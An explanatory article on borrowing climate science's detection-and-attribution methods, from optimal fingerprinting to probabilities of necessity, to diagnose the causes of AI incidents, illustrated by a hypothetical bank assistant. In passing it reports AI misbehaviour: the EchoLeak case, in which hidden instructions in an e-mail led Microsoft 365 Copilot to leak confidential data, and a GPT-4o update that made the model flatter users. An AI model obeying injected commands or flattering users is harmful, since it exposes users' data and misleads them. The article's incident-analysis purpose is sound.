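# Diagnosing the causes of AI incidents with detection-and-attribution methods from climate science

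## Two questions after an AI failure: what changed, and why

Detection and attribution is the part of climate science that establishes whether the climate has changed and how much each possible cause contributed. Climate scientists developed it for a system that fluctuates on its own and responds to several influences at once. Deployed AI systems do the same, and after a failure the people who run them face similar questions about what changed and why.

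Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI assistant, and complaints about it rise from 40 one week to 80 the next. During the same month, the bank has moved the assistant to a newer model, rewritten its instructions and connected it to a search tool. Someone will want to immediately undo the most recent change.

The bank can use its complaint record to determine whether the assistant is really worse, without knowing anything about the three changes. It needs the complaint counts for many earlier weeks, the number of conversations behind each count, and a note of any edits to the complaint form. If weekly complaints have ranged between 30 and 85 all year, a week with 80 is not unusual. If a marketing campaign has doubled the number of customers, the complaint rate has not changed.

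To find out what made the assistant worse, the bank needs other evidence: when each change reached each group of customers, a rough idea of the damage each change would do, and ideally a run of the assistant with one change undone. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. The bank may be certain that the assistant got worse without knowing why. It may also know that the new instructions cause a certain mistake, but not whether that mistake accounts for any of the 40 extra complaints.

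### Detection and attribution

The standard definitions come from a 2009 expert meeting held by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) defines detection as demonstrating that the climate, or a system the climate affects, has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason for the change. A change is detected if internal variability alone would have had only a small probability of producing it, for example less than 10%. Internal variability is how a system fluctuates when none of the candidate causes is acting. *Drawing the Causal Chain* (Wehner, 2023), a teaching module for judges, gives the example of El Niño, which moves heat around the Pacific every few years and changes winters in North Dakota.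 An assistant's behavior also fluctuates, because most language models choose their words partly at random and customers ask different things at the end of the month. The 10% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a bank that ran a new test every week would raise about five false alarms a year.

Hegerl and colleagues define attribution as evaluating the relative contributions of several causal factors to a change or event, and assigning a statistical confidence to the result. An engineer who names the new search tool as the cause has done neither. The guidance paper did not go through formal IPCC review, but its distinction between detection and attribution has lasted. *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) uses the IPCC's 2021 definitions, which still separate finding a change from explaining it.

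Attribution depends on a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without a given cause. Climate scientists get theirs from simulations that leave the cause out. Attributions can still be wrong because of confounding factors, which affect the thing under study but are not accounted for in the study's design. Changes in measurement can also mislead. Hegerl and colleagues note that ships once measured sea temperature in buckets and later at the engine intake, and that the two methods differ systematically. Similarly, when a bank puts a complaint button on every screen, it changes how it collects complaints, so the counts from before and after are not directly comparable.

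Climate scientists disagree about whether attribution has to wait for detection. Hegerl and colleagues require a detected change first, either in the variable itself or in one closely tied to it. For instance, heatwaves may be too rare to show a trend even when the average temperature that governs their frequency shows a clear one. RealClimate's *Watching the detections* (2022), a post on a blog written by climate scientists, treats the two as separate exercises. Detection needs only an estimate of the climate without the effect, whereas attribution also needs an estimate of the climate with it. In simulations of global temperature, the runs with and without human influences diverge around 1920. The observed temperature left the natural range only in the early 1980s, so an effect that the models can attribute was present for about 60 years before anyone could have detected it.

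Both positions make sense for an AI system, depending on the evidence available. A bank that can put the same 10,000 questions to the assistant under the old and the new instructions may measure an effect that would stay hidden in the weekly complaints for months, so it has no reason to wait for detection before looking for the cause. An investigator who has only complaint counts and a list of release dates, and who proposes a cause before detecting a change, is quite likely explaining noise. RealClimate concedes that the result of going straight to attribution is only as good as the model used to estimate what would have happened without the suspected cause.

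### Where a cause can sit

Definitions of an AI incident vary in how much harm they require. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events where an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard" instead. A wider definition is more useful for diagnosis, because a wrong payment that a clerk catches in time has the same causes as one that goes through. Under this wider definition, an AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of an AI system, in use or under test, causes harm or clearly departs from what its operators intended.

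Those causes can be in any of seven layers. Most of the inner layers, and many of the examples in the table, come from Ezell and colleagues.

| Layer | What it contains | How a fault there can show itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The text a model learns from, and the ratings that steer it | Raters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, and the model learns to flatter |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that make up the model | A direct edit to the weights fixes one behaviour and lowers performance elsewhere |
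| Harness | The software that gives the model its instructions, memory, settings and tools | A new instruction drags a political topic into unrelated conversations |
| Serving infrastructure | The machines and programs that run the model for many people at once | The same input gives different outputs under different loads |
| Tools | The browsers, databases and accounts through which the system acts | A usage limit blocks the order history, and customers get generic advice |
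| Users | The people who make requests, and the material they bring | A request is ambiguous, or an attacker's e-mail carries hidden commands |
| Organisation | The staff, procedures and incentives of developer and operator | Reviewers approve each change singly and nobody tries them together |

The political topic comes from a real case in May 2025, when a change to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. The serving layer is easy to overlook because people tend to think of a model as a fixed object. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of AI agents, point out that a server handling several requests together adds its numbers in a different order, and that the tiny rounding differences are enough to prevent exact repetition. Aviation's standard scheme for classifying human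 error has long included the outermost layer, running from the unsafe act up to the habits of the organisation. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of AI incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticises work on the model alone for neglecting failures of human oversight and harms that arise when an organisation builds a system into its operations.

An incident seldom has causes in only one layer. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. The failure involved the attacker's e-mail, a harness that failed to filter inputs or outputs, and a model that followed a command it should have ignored. Each of these is a contributing factor, meaning a condition that made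 the failure more likely or worse without being its only cause.

The climate definition of attribution starts to fit less well here. "Relative contributions" suggests shares of a whole, which make sense when effects add up, as warming from one gas roughly adds to warming from another. In a case like EchoLeak, either a working filter or a model that ignored the command would have prevented the leak by itself. The whole harm can then be attributed to each factor, so the contributions add up to more than 100%. Du and Chen explicitly allow this in their system, where degrees of responsibility need not sum to one.

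Combinations cause trouble in slow changes too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The company had altered how it used feedback from users, memory and fresher data. According to its account, which Ezell and colleagues quote, the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but together may have tipped the model towards flattery. As with the bank, testing each change alone could have revealed no problem. Even OpenAI, with full access to the model and its history, offered its explanation as a hypothesis. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a log of what changed in each version, which would at least give investigators a list of possible causes.

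### Rates, events and two senses of "cause"

An AI failure can be a change in a rate, such as a doubling of complaints, or a single event, such as the transfer of one customer's savings to the wrong account. For a change in a rate, the investigator compares thousands of conversations from before and after some date, and no single conversation matters much. For an event, the investigator wants the most complete record possible of one run and a way to run it again.

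A single event gives very little information about a rate. RealClimate notes that the United Kingdom's first 40°C day, in July 2022, can't show a trend by itself. The solution is to lower the threshold to 39°C, 38°C or 37°C until there are enough days above it to show whether the odds are changing. After a grave failure, such as a transfer to the wrong account, an operator can likewise count milder failures of the same kind, such as wrong transfers that the assistant proposed and the customer refused. That count helps show whether the assistant has become more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the original transfer went to the wrong account.

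The word "cause" changes meaning between the two. Suppose the bank's assistant holds 10,000 conversations a week, and the new instructions raise the share with a wrong answer from 1% to 2%, or from about 100 a week to about 200. The instructions clearly caused the increase, and climate scientists would report a probability ratio of 2, meaning that the instructions doubled the probability of a wrong answer. Then a customer who received one of the 200 wrong answers asks whether the new instructions are to blame for it. If the new instructions prevented none of the errors that the old ones would have produced, about half of the 200 would have occurred anyway, and we can't tell from the totals which half this one belongs to. The customer is asking about a cause in a stricter sense, something without which this wrong answer would not have occurred, which lawyers call a but-for cause.

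A but-for cause need not be enough to produce a failure, and a set of conditions that is enough may contain nothing indispensable. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, using a simulated car that crashes while a neural network steers it down a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to reproduce the crash with all the others removed. Yet removing only obstacle 3 from the full track does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two alone would not cause it. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure therefore needs a different list of conditions from one who wants to prevent it, and neither list follows from the other.

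This kind of redundancy defeats the simplest test an investigator might try. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and investigating systems of several AI agents, includes a but-for test that replays a recorded run with one agent silenced and estimates the chance that the harm disappears. When either of two agents could have done the damage alone, that chance is close to zero for both, so by this test neither is responsible. Du and Chen handle the same case with a graded measure from the formal study of causation. An agent's score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other things that would have to change before its action became decisive. Here n is 1 for each agent, so each scores a half. Climate scientists have faced this problem too, and *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) applies the formal theory of necessary and sufficient causes to global warming.

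### Three traditions, and a transfer that nobody has yet made

Three fields have methods for answering these questions. Climate scientists compare the observed record with simulations that include or omit each possible cause, looking for the pattern, or fingerprint, that each cause would leave. Machine-learning engineers debug a system by removing a component, an instruction or a batch of training data and checking what difference it makes. Accident investigators, especially in aviation, use records and interviews to work back from a failure to the conditions that made it possible.

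Applying the climate method to AI incidents is still a proposal. No published work appears to have done it, though most of the parts exist separately. Lucarini and Chekroun (2022), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, extend the mathematics of fingerprints from the climate to complex systems in general, but do not discuss AI failures. Yaacov and colleagues, Du and Chen, and *HANSARD* all rerun an AI failure with something removed, which gives a counterfactual for a single event. They start from a known failure, so they do not test whether the failure rate has changed. Climate scientists, for their part, use machine learning to attribute extreme weather. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025), five machine-learning models that predicted about equally well gave widely different estimates of how much of one day's extreme fire risk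 was due to climate change. Anyone using such models to attribute AI incidents could face the same problem, because a model that forecasts well may still be poor at estimating what would have happened otherwise.

AI investigators have one large advantage over climate scientists. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments on the climate system, which are impossible, so climate scientists use simulations instead. An operator who has kept the old weights, instructions and tool versions can rerun the actual AI system without the suspected cause, as often as the budget allows. This holds for the inner layers of the table, but the operator can't rerun the behavior of the customers who wrote to the bank's assistant that week, or of the managers who approved three changes in one month.

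## How climate scientists attribute a long-term change

Greenhouse gases, a brighter sun and volcanic eruptions all change the temperature, but in different places, at different heights and at different times. A climate model predicts the pattern for each cause, and a regression estimates how much of each pattern the measurements contain. The physicist Klaus Hasselmann worked out the basic idea of this method, called optimal fingerprinting, in 1979. Climate scientists still use it more than any other method for long-term changes.

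### Why the pattern comes first

Hasselmann's 1979 paper dealt with a climate that has settled into a new state. *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (Hasselmann, 1993) extended the method to changes that unfold over time. Both rely on the observation that a real change is very hard to find in a large set of measurements unless one knows roughly what it looks like.

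Suppose a record has 1,000 independent readings, each with a noise of one unit, and some cause has shifted them along a particular pattern. An investigator who knows the pattern can combine the readings into a single number, in which the shift might be five times as large as the noise. Without the pattern, the investigator can only add up the squares of all 1,000 readings and check whether the total is unusual. Noise alone gives a total of about 1,000, typically within 45 either way, and that same shift adds only 25. Hasselmann calls this situation a "needle in a haystack". Investigators can avoid it by fixing the pattern beforehand, from a climate model or from physics, since a pattern chosen after looking at the record would also fit the noise.

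Hasselmann also showed that the best filter for finding a change is C⁻¹g, where g is the predicted pattern and C is the covariance matrix of internal variability, which records how much each reading fluctuates and how closely each pair fluctuates together. Multiplying by the inverse of C usually changes the pattern, giving noisy readings less weight. When readings are independent, one with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight, so a region with modest warming but little variability can be more informative than a highly variable region with a lot of warming. The filter is called "optimal" because it makes the signal as large as possible relative to the noise. Hasselmann called this weighted filter the "fingerprint", but recent papers use the term for the predicted pattern itself.

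### The regression

Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, rewrote the method as a standard linear regression, which made textbook statistical checks available. With several causes, the model is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is the list of observed changes, each x is the pattern that a climate model predicts for one cause, and ε is internal variability, with covariance C. Each β is a scaling factor that multiplies the predicted pattern to match the observations. A β of 1 means the model has the size of the effect right, 0.5 means the real effect is half as large as predicted, and 0 means there is no effect.

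Ordinary least squares would treat all readings as equally reliable and unrelated to one another. Allen and Tett use generalised least squares, which takes C into account:

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀC⁻¹y

The columns of the matrix X are the predicted patterns. The last part, XᵀC⁻¹y, measures how well the observations match each pattern after allowing for noise. The inverse, (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹, corrects for overlap between patterns, so that the same warming isn't counted twice when two causes have similar patterns. It also gives the variances of the estimates, and therefore their confidence intervals.

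Climate scientists then check whether the interval for each β includes 0 or 1. If it excludes 0, they have detected the cause's effect. If it also includes 1, the size of the effect agrees with the prediction, which supports attribution. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) still states the rules this way. An interval can include 1 just because it is very wide, so including 1 means little unless the interval also excludes 0. Allen and Tett discuss a stricter definition from Hasselmann, under which attribution also requires ruling out every physically plausible alternative. They point out that this is logically impossible unless physics limits the alternatives to a short list.

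The matrix C has to describe the climate with none of the causes acting, but people have been changing the atmosphere for most of the thermometer record. Climate scientists therefore use a control run, a simulation of many centuries in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay constant. They cut it into segments as long as the real record and calculate the same quantities from each segment as from the observations. The spread of these quantities across the segments is their estimate of internal variability. If a real influence has an unknown history, such as an unrecorded change in the sun, they have to treat it as extra noise and increase the variance.

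Even 2,000 simulated years contain only a few dozen independent segments. That is far too few to estimate how thousands of readings vary together, and a covariance matrix estimated from them has no inverse. But a few large patterns make up much of the climate's variability. *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives those related to El Niño as an example. Allen and Tett keep only the strongest patterns of the control run, and the number they keep matters a great deal.

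### A worked example

An invented example has three temperature changes, each with independent noise of 0.2°C. The candidate causes are greenhouse gases and a brighter sun.

| Layer | Greenhouse pattern | Solar pattern | Observed change | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Lower atmosphere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Stratosphere | −1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Because the noise is the same everywhere, C drops out of the estimate, and the formula reduces to two equations. The numbers in them come from multiplying the columns together and adding up:

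3β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 2.6

0.5β₁ + 0.75β₂ = 0.4

The solution is β = 0.875 for greenhouse gases and β = −0.05 for the sun. The 95% interval for greenhouse gases, 0.635 to 1.115, excludes 0 and includes 1, so greenhouse gases have an effect of about the predicted size. The solar interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.43. It includes 0, so no solar effect is detectable, and it excludes 1, so an effect of the predicted size would be hard to reconcile with the data. Multiplying each β by its pattern gives the contributions. Of the 0.9°C of surface warming, greenhouse gases account for 0.875°C and the sun for −0.025°C, which leaves 0.05°C unexplained.

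The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, makes this separation possible. Carbon dioxide traps heat near the ground, but higher up it helps the thin air radiate heat into space, so adding more warms the lower layers and cools the stratosphere. A brighter sun would warm all three layers. Without the stratospheric reading, the two patterns have the same shape, and the regression can estimate only the sum β₁ + 0.5β₂, which is about 0.85. The data would then fit either greenhouse gases at 85% of their predicted strength with no solar effect, or a sun at 170% of its predicted strength with no greenhouse effect.

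The result also depends on which possible causes are on the list. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, and in this example its pattern might be (0, 0, −1). Twice the solar pattern plus twice the ozone pattern equals the greenhouse pattern, so once ozone is on the list, an investigator cannot use the three readings alone to distinguish the effect of greenhouse gases from a combination of solar and ozone effects. The investigator would need readings from more latitudes and heights, or the dates when each influence grew.

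### Checking the noise

All the intervals depend on C. If the climate model fluctuates less than the real climate, the intervals are too narrow, and causes that had no effect may seem to have had one. The weighting makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the readings with the least simulated noise.

Allen and Tett's safeguard is the residual consistency test. It takes what is left of the observations after subtracting the fitted patterns and checks whether the remainder is about as large as internal variability should be. The test statistic is

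r² = (y − Xβ̂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − Xβ̂)

If C is right and the noise is normally distributed, r² follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of dimensions in the analysis minus the number of causes.

In the example, the residuals are 0.05, −0.05 and 0, so r² is 0.005/0.04, or 0.125. With three readings and two causes, there is one degree of freedom, and r² would have to exceed 3.84 for the fit to fail the test at the 5% level. Suppose instead that the climate model's estimate of the noise were ten times too small, at 0.02°C. The estimates would be the same, but the solar interval would shrink to between −0.098 and −0.002. Because that interval excludes 0, the regression would appear to show that a brighter sun cools the Earth. But r² would be 12.5, so the fit would fail the test.

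Allen and Tett's results depended on how many patterns of variability they kept. They compared weather-balloon temperatures from 1961–80 with those from 1986–95. For the predicted patterns, they used four simulations with greenhouse gases alone and four that also included sulphate pollution and ozone loss. When they kept 12 patterns of variability, they could detect the greenhouse effect but could not exclude a zero effect from sulphates and ozone. With only 4, they could detect neither. With 16, they seemed to detect both, with narrow uncertainty intervals. But the residual test failed beyond 12 or 13 patterns, so they called the results at 16 meaningless. An analyst who chose the number that gave the most interesting result would have published a false detection.

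They were also cautious about significance. They kept 310 years of the control run for testing, about ten times the length of the observations, so they thought it unwise to quote probabilities much below 10%. They preferred to report that the control run had not left a given range in 310 years. Similarly, a bank with only ten weeks of complaints from before it changed its AI assistant can't call a bad week a one-in-a-thousand event.

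The test can't detect an error in the model's variability that exactly resembles the greenhouse pattern, because the regression absorbs the error into β and the residuals look fine. Noise in the predicted patterns also pulls the estimates towards zero, and averaging four simulations still leaves a quarter of the noise variance of one. *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025) describes how the field moved to total least squares, a form of regression that allows for errors in both the patterns and the observations.

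### How much of the warming people caused

In 1990 the IPCC wrote that it was not yet possible to attribute all or even most of the observed warming to greenhouse gases. In 2001 it reported that studies "consistently find evidence" of human influence in the previous 35 to 50 years, according to *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief. Its latest full assessment, from 2021, attributes 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 to people, with a likely range (at least 66% probability) of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

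The next assessment is about two years away, but *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) updates the figure with the same methods. It attributes 1.24°C (1.0 to 1.5°C) of warming to people for 2016–2025, compared with 1.26°C observed. For 2025 alone, it estimates 1.37°C (1.1 to 1.7°C) of human-caused warming.

These numbers come from three methods, including fingerprinting. Another starts from the known history of influences on the Earth's heat balance, and the third combines simulations with observations differently from fingerprinting. The central estimate is the average of the three, and the range covers the uncertainty of each. The methods agree less well on the current rate of warming. Fingerprinting gives a higher rate than the other two because the limited number of simulations leaves some internal variability in the predicted patterns.

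Greenhouse gases alone would have caused more than 1.5°C of warming by 2016–2025, but other human influences, mostly particles in the air, offset part of that warming. Greenhouse gases are therefore responsible for more than 100% of the observed warming. These contributions still add up to the total because some are negative, whereas in a case like EchoLeak the shares of responsibility overlap and don't add up to the total.

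### Where the method is weak

Causes with similar patterns are hard to separate, even if the patterns aren't identical. If the sun in the worked example is replaced with a cause whose pattern is (0.5, 0.5, −0.4), almost the greenhouse pattern at half the size, the estimate for greenhouse gases becomes 1.1, with an interval from about −1.15 to 3.35. The investigator could detect neither cause, even though the data haven't changed and something has obviously warmed the surface. *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming* (2016) suggests using fewer patterns when the regression becomes unstable. This usually means merging similar causes, which lets the investigator estimate their joint effect but not each cause's share.

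Imperfect climate models are a harder problem, because they supply both the patterns and the noise. Models differ considerably in how much they fluctuate. Sippel (2021) reports that the observed warming trend is far outside the internal variability of many models, but only about twice the standard deviation of the most variable ones. If those models were right, internal variability could have produced a substantial part of the warming, though this would be highly unlikely. A second model is an imperfect check because climate models often share whole components and can share mistakes, as Allen and Tett point out.

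The economist Ross McKitrick argues in *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed* (2021) that Allen and Tett's method is statistically invalid and its results "unreliable and largely meaningless". Allen and Tett had appealed to the Gauss–Markov theorem, which gives the conditions under which least squares produces the most precise unbiased estimate. McKitrick objects that they left out one of these conditions, that the noise must average zero whatever the patterns are. This condition fails if the regression omits a cause that resembles one of the patterns.

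The invented example shows that the worry is legitimate. Suppose greenhouse gases had done nothing, and a much brighter sun and a loss of ozone had together produced changes of (0.9, 0.9, −0.9). An investigator who left ozone off the list of possible causes would get a β of 0.9 for greenhouse gases and 0 for the sun. The residuals would be zero, so the consistency test would not detect the error. Only outside evidence, such as direct measurements of the sun and ozone, could expose it.

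McKitrick also objects that Allen and Tett never defined precisely what their test checks or how often it would miss a fault, and that the noise estimate comes from models with a strong greenhouse effect built in. The second objection seems weaker, because greenhouse gases stay constant in a control run, so the model's response to them has little effect on the noise estimate. More generally, the method needs control runs that are independent of the observations and give a noise estimate that converges on the real noise as the data grow. If the noise estimate is off, the scaling factors are still right on average under the usual regression conditions, but they are no longer the most precise available, and their confidence intervals can be misleading.

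Myles Allen has replied to the criticism, but McKitrick (2022) maintains that there is no good basis for believing the method unbiased. In *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) examined a related objection, that any two rising series will correlate whether or not one causes the other. They concluded that fingerprinting very likely avoids this problem for global average temperature. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations*, estimated the regression differently and also found a human effect on warming.

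McKitrick is right that passing the residual test doesn't prove an attribution. Allen and Tett had already said this in 1999, writing that a formal study can only show consistency because nobody can prove that every alternative has been considered. For global warming, basic physics and methods that don't use this regression also support the attribution. Anyone who applied the regression to a new field, such as failures of AI systems, would start without that support and should take McKitrick's point about omitted causes seriously.

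### Attribution without a climate model

Some researchers use observations alone, without climate models. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024) describes how to do this with an idea that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" a second if its past values improve predictions of the second, compared with predictions based on the second's own past and any other known influences. To test this, the analyst fits one regression with the suspected cause and another without it, and compares their errors with an F-test.

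Both series must be stationary, meaning that their average and variability don't drift over time. Otherwise almost anything that has grown over the past century would appear to explain global warming. Risser and colleagues give ice cream sales and the number of pet dogs as examples. The usual remedy is to analyse year-to-year changes instead of levels.

They test the method on global average temperature from 1900 to 2015. Their suspected cause is the combined effect of greenhouse gases and human-made particles on the Earth's heat balance, and they account for volcanoes and El Niño as other influences. Including the human influence improves the predictions, with a p-value of 0.07. This is significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1, to match what the IPCC calls "very likely". The p-values for volcanoes and El Niño are below 0.001.

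Risser and colleagues also use the fitted regression to estimate a counterfactual. They replace the human influence of 2015 with that of the early 1900s, keep volcanoes and El Niño the same, and compare the predicted temperatures. The difference is 0.77°C, with a range of 0.19 to 1.34°C that they call a 90% interval in one place and a 66% interval in another. They take the agreement with the IPCC's 1.07°C as evidence that their method gets the right answer for the right reason. That seems generous, since a range this wide would agree with almost any plausible amount of warming. The same calculation can also give probabilities for a single extreme event.

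Human influence has grown smoothly, with year-to-year changes of less than 10% of its full range, so the regression has little variation from which to estimate its effect. El Niño, by comparison, swings by more than 60% of its range. The weak result for human influence therefore doesn't mean that volcanoes matter more to global warming. The method also can't separate greenhouse gases from particles, because the two have grown together while pushing the temperature in opposite directions. Risser and colleagues enter them as a sum, which assumes that both have the same effect per unit.

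A predictive relationship is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a hidden third influence may drive both series. Climate models can help researchers choose which influences to include. Models simulate local changes in United States rainfall poorly, so Risser and colleagues used simulations to decide which causes and natural cycles belonged in the regression, then estimated the effects from rain-gauge records alone. A company that has a long complaint record but no longer has the old version of its AI system could similarly estimate effects from observations. The effects of software releases would be easier to detect than a smooth trend because releases happen on definite dates, but the effects of two releases that always reached customers together would be as hard to separate as those of greenhouse gases and particles.

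## How climate scientists attribute a single extreme event

To attribute a single flood or heatwave, climate scientists estimate how much a cause changed the odds of the event. Fingerprinting is unsuited to single events because it relies on changes that build up over decades. The idea of estimating changed odds goes back to January 2003, when the Thames was rising about 30 centimetres from Myles Allen's kitchen door in Oxford and someone on the radio was explaining that nobody could attribute this particular flood to greenhouse gases. In an article he wrote that month, quoted by Tandon, Allen asked whether such attributions were impossible in principle or only for the time being.

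### The odds with and without the cause

A few months later, Europe had what was probably its hottest summer since at least 1500. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) estimated how much human influence had raised the risk of such a heatwave. They called whether it had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense an "ill-posed question", because almost any such event might have happened by chance in an unmodified climate.

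They defined the event as a summer in which the average temperature over a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean was more than 1.6°C above its 1961–1990 average. Since 1851, only the summer of 2003 had passed that threshold. They then used a climate model to estimate how often a summer would pass it with human influence and how often with only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes. The probability with the cause present is p₁, and the probability with it absent is p₀. Two numbers summarise the comparison:

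probability ratio = p₁/p₀

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p₀/p₁

Their best estimate of the fraction was 0.75, according to the IPCC (2007). This corresponds to a ratio of 4, meaning that human influence would have made such summers four times as common. Their published conclusion was more cautious: they were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk, which puts the fraction at 0.5 or above. They assumed that people had made the average summer hotter without making summers more variable. The IPCC cited some evidence of a weak increase in variability, which would make extreme summers more common still.

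The ratio becomes unstable when the event almost never happens without the cause. In *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change*, Wehner (2023) describes the Texas summer of 2011, which was about 2.5°C hotter than average and roughly a 1-in-30-year event at the time. Without human influence, such a summer was estimated to occur once in 66 million years. That implies a ratio of about two million, but no simulation can support a figure so far outside its range. Wehner would report only the uncertainty interval, 16 to infinity, and say that climate change made the summer at least 16 times as likely.

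### What counts as the event

Both probabilities refer to a class of events, such as all summers at least as hot as 2003, and researchers have to decide which events belong in it. World Weather Attribution is a group that publishes studies soon after disasters. Its paper *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution* sums up more than two dozen of these studies and reports that this decision was harder and more important than the group had expected. The study of the 2003 summer averaged temperatures over a continent and a season, whereas tens of thousands of people had died in cities during the hottest ten days.

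Averaging over a large region smooths out local weather. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) notes that it also raises the probability ratio. An investigator can therefore get a higher ratio for the same heatwave just by choosing a larger region.

World Weather Attribution tries to choose a measure that is closely related to the damage but that climate models can still simulate. For heat in India, where outdoor workers are at risk, it uses the hottest day of the year. In Europe and North America, where the most vulnerable people are indoors, it uses the highest three-day average temperature. It doesn't use the number of deaths. Heat plans in Europe after 2003 cut deaths per degree by a factor of two or three, so a death count would reflect changes in preparation as well as in the weather. A bank would have the same problem if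 it counted the money customers lost through its AI assistant instead of the assistant's wrong transfers, because losses would also fall if clerks got better at catching those transfers.

### The protocol and the heatwave of June 2026

Philip and colleagues describe the group's procedure in eight steps. The group chooses an event based on its severity, regardless of the result it expects, and then defines the event. Next, it fits a statistical distribution for extremes to the weather records, allowing the distribution to shift with global temperature. This shows how rare the event is today and how much its odds have changed, but not why they changed.

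To identify the cause, the group needs climate models, which it tests first. It checks whether a model can produce such an event, whether the model's extremes have about the right spread, and whether they arise from the right kind of weather. Many models fail for heavy rain because they put an unphysical upper limit on it. At least two models have to pass, and the group calculates a probability ratio from each one that does. Since a model may be a degree or two too hot, the group matches events by rarity, not temperature. If the weather records show that an event comes once in 100 years, the group looks at the model's own 100-year event.

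The group then combines the model results with the weather records. If the two disagree badly, it widens the uncertainty or makes no attribution. Before publishing, it examines who was exposed and how well prepared they were, which can change the diagnosis. In São Paulo, the group found that climate change had not worsened the drought of 2014–2015. The water shortages came mainly from a population that had grown by about 20% in 20 years and used more water per person.

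In June 2026 the group published its analysis of a record heatwave in western Europe while it was still under way. Climate Change Post's *Today's heatwave in Europe virtually impossible just 50 years ago* reports that in the climate of 2003, the heatwave would have been about ten times less likely, and its night-time temperatures more than a hundred times less likely. The attributable fractions are therefore about 0.9 and more than 0.99. The days would have been about 2°C cooler in 2003 and 3.5°C cooler in 1976, when such heat in June would have been virtually impossible.

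These figures use earlier climates as the counterfactual, but people had already warmed the planet by 1976. ClimaMeter (2026), a rapid attribution project, reports the finding as a comparison with 1976. Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald (2026), reports that the heat would have been virtually impossible without human-caused climate change. That claim follows from the comparison only if people caused the warming since 1976, a premise that fingerprinting studies support.

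### Necessary and sufficient causes

A fraction of attributable risk of 0.9 describes a class of heatwaves. Saying that one particular heatwave had a 90% chance of not happening without human influence requires further assumptions. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) set out these assumptions in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both were present. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the event, given that both were absent.

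Ireland's warm nights in May 2026 show where the formulas come from. WASITUS (2026), an Irish study, estimates that such nights came in one year out of 8 before industrialisation and now come in one out of 3. If the same 24 years of weather happened in both climates, the warm nights would come in 3 of those years in the old climate and 8 in the present one. If warming never prevents such nights, the 3 years are among the 8, and warming accounts for the other 5.

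Of the 8 years with warm nights in the present climate, 5 would not have had them otherwise, so the probability of necessity is 5/8. In the old climate, 21 years had no warm nights, and warming would bring them to 5 of those, so the probability of sufficiency is 5/21. The probability that warming is both necessary and sufficient is 5/24. In general:

probability of necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

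probability of both = p₁ − p₀

The probability of necessity equals the fraction of attributable risk, but only if the cause is unconfounded and never prevents the event.

Hannart and colleagues illustrate confounding with a barometer, which falls before rain but doesn't cause it. Low air pressure causes both. Suppose the barometer falls on every day when air pressure is low and on no others, and it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the rest. The formula gives the barometer's fall a probability of necessity of 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875, even though holding the needle still would not prevent any rain.

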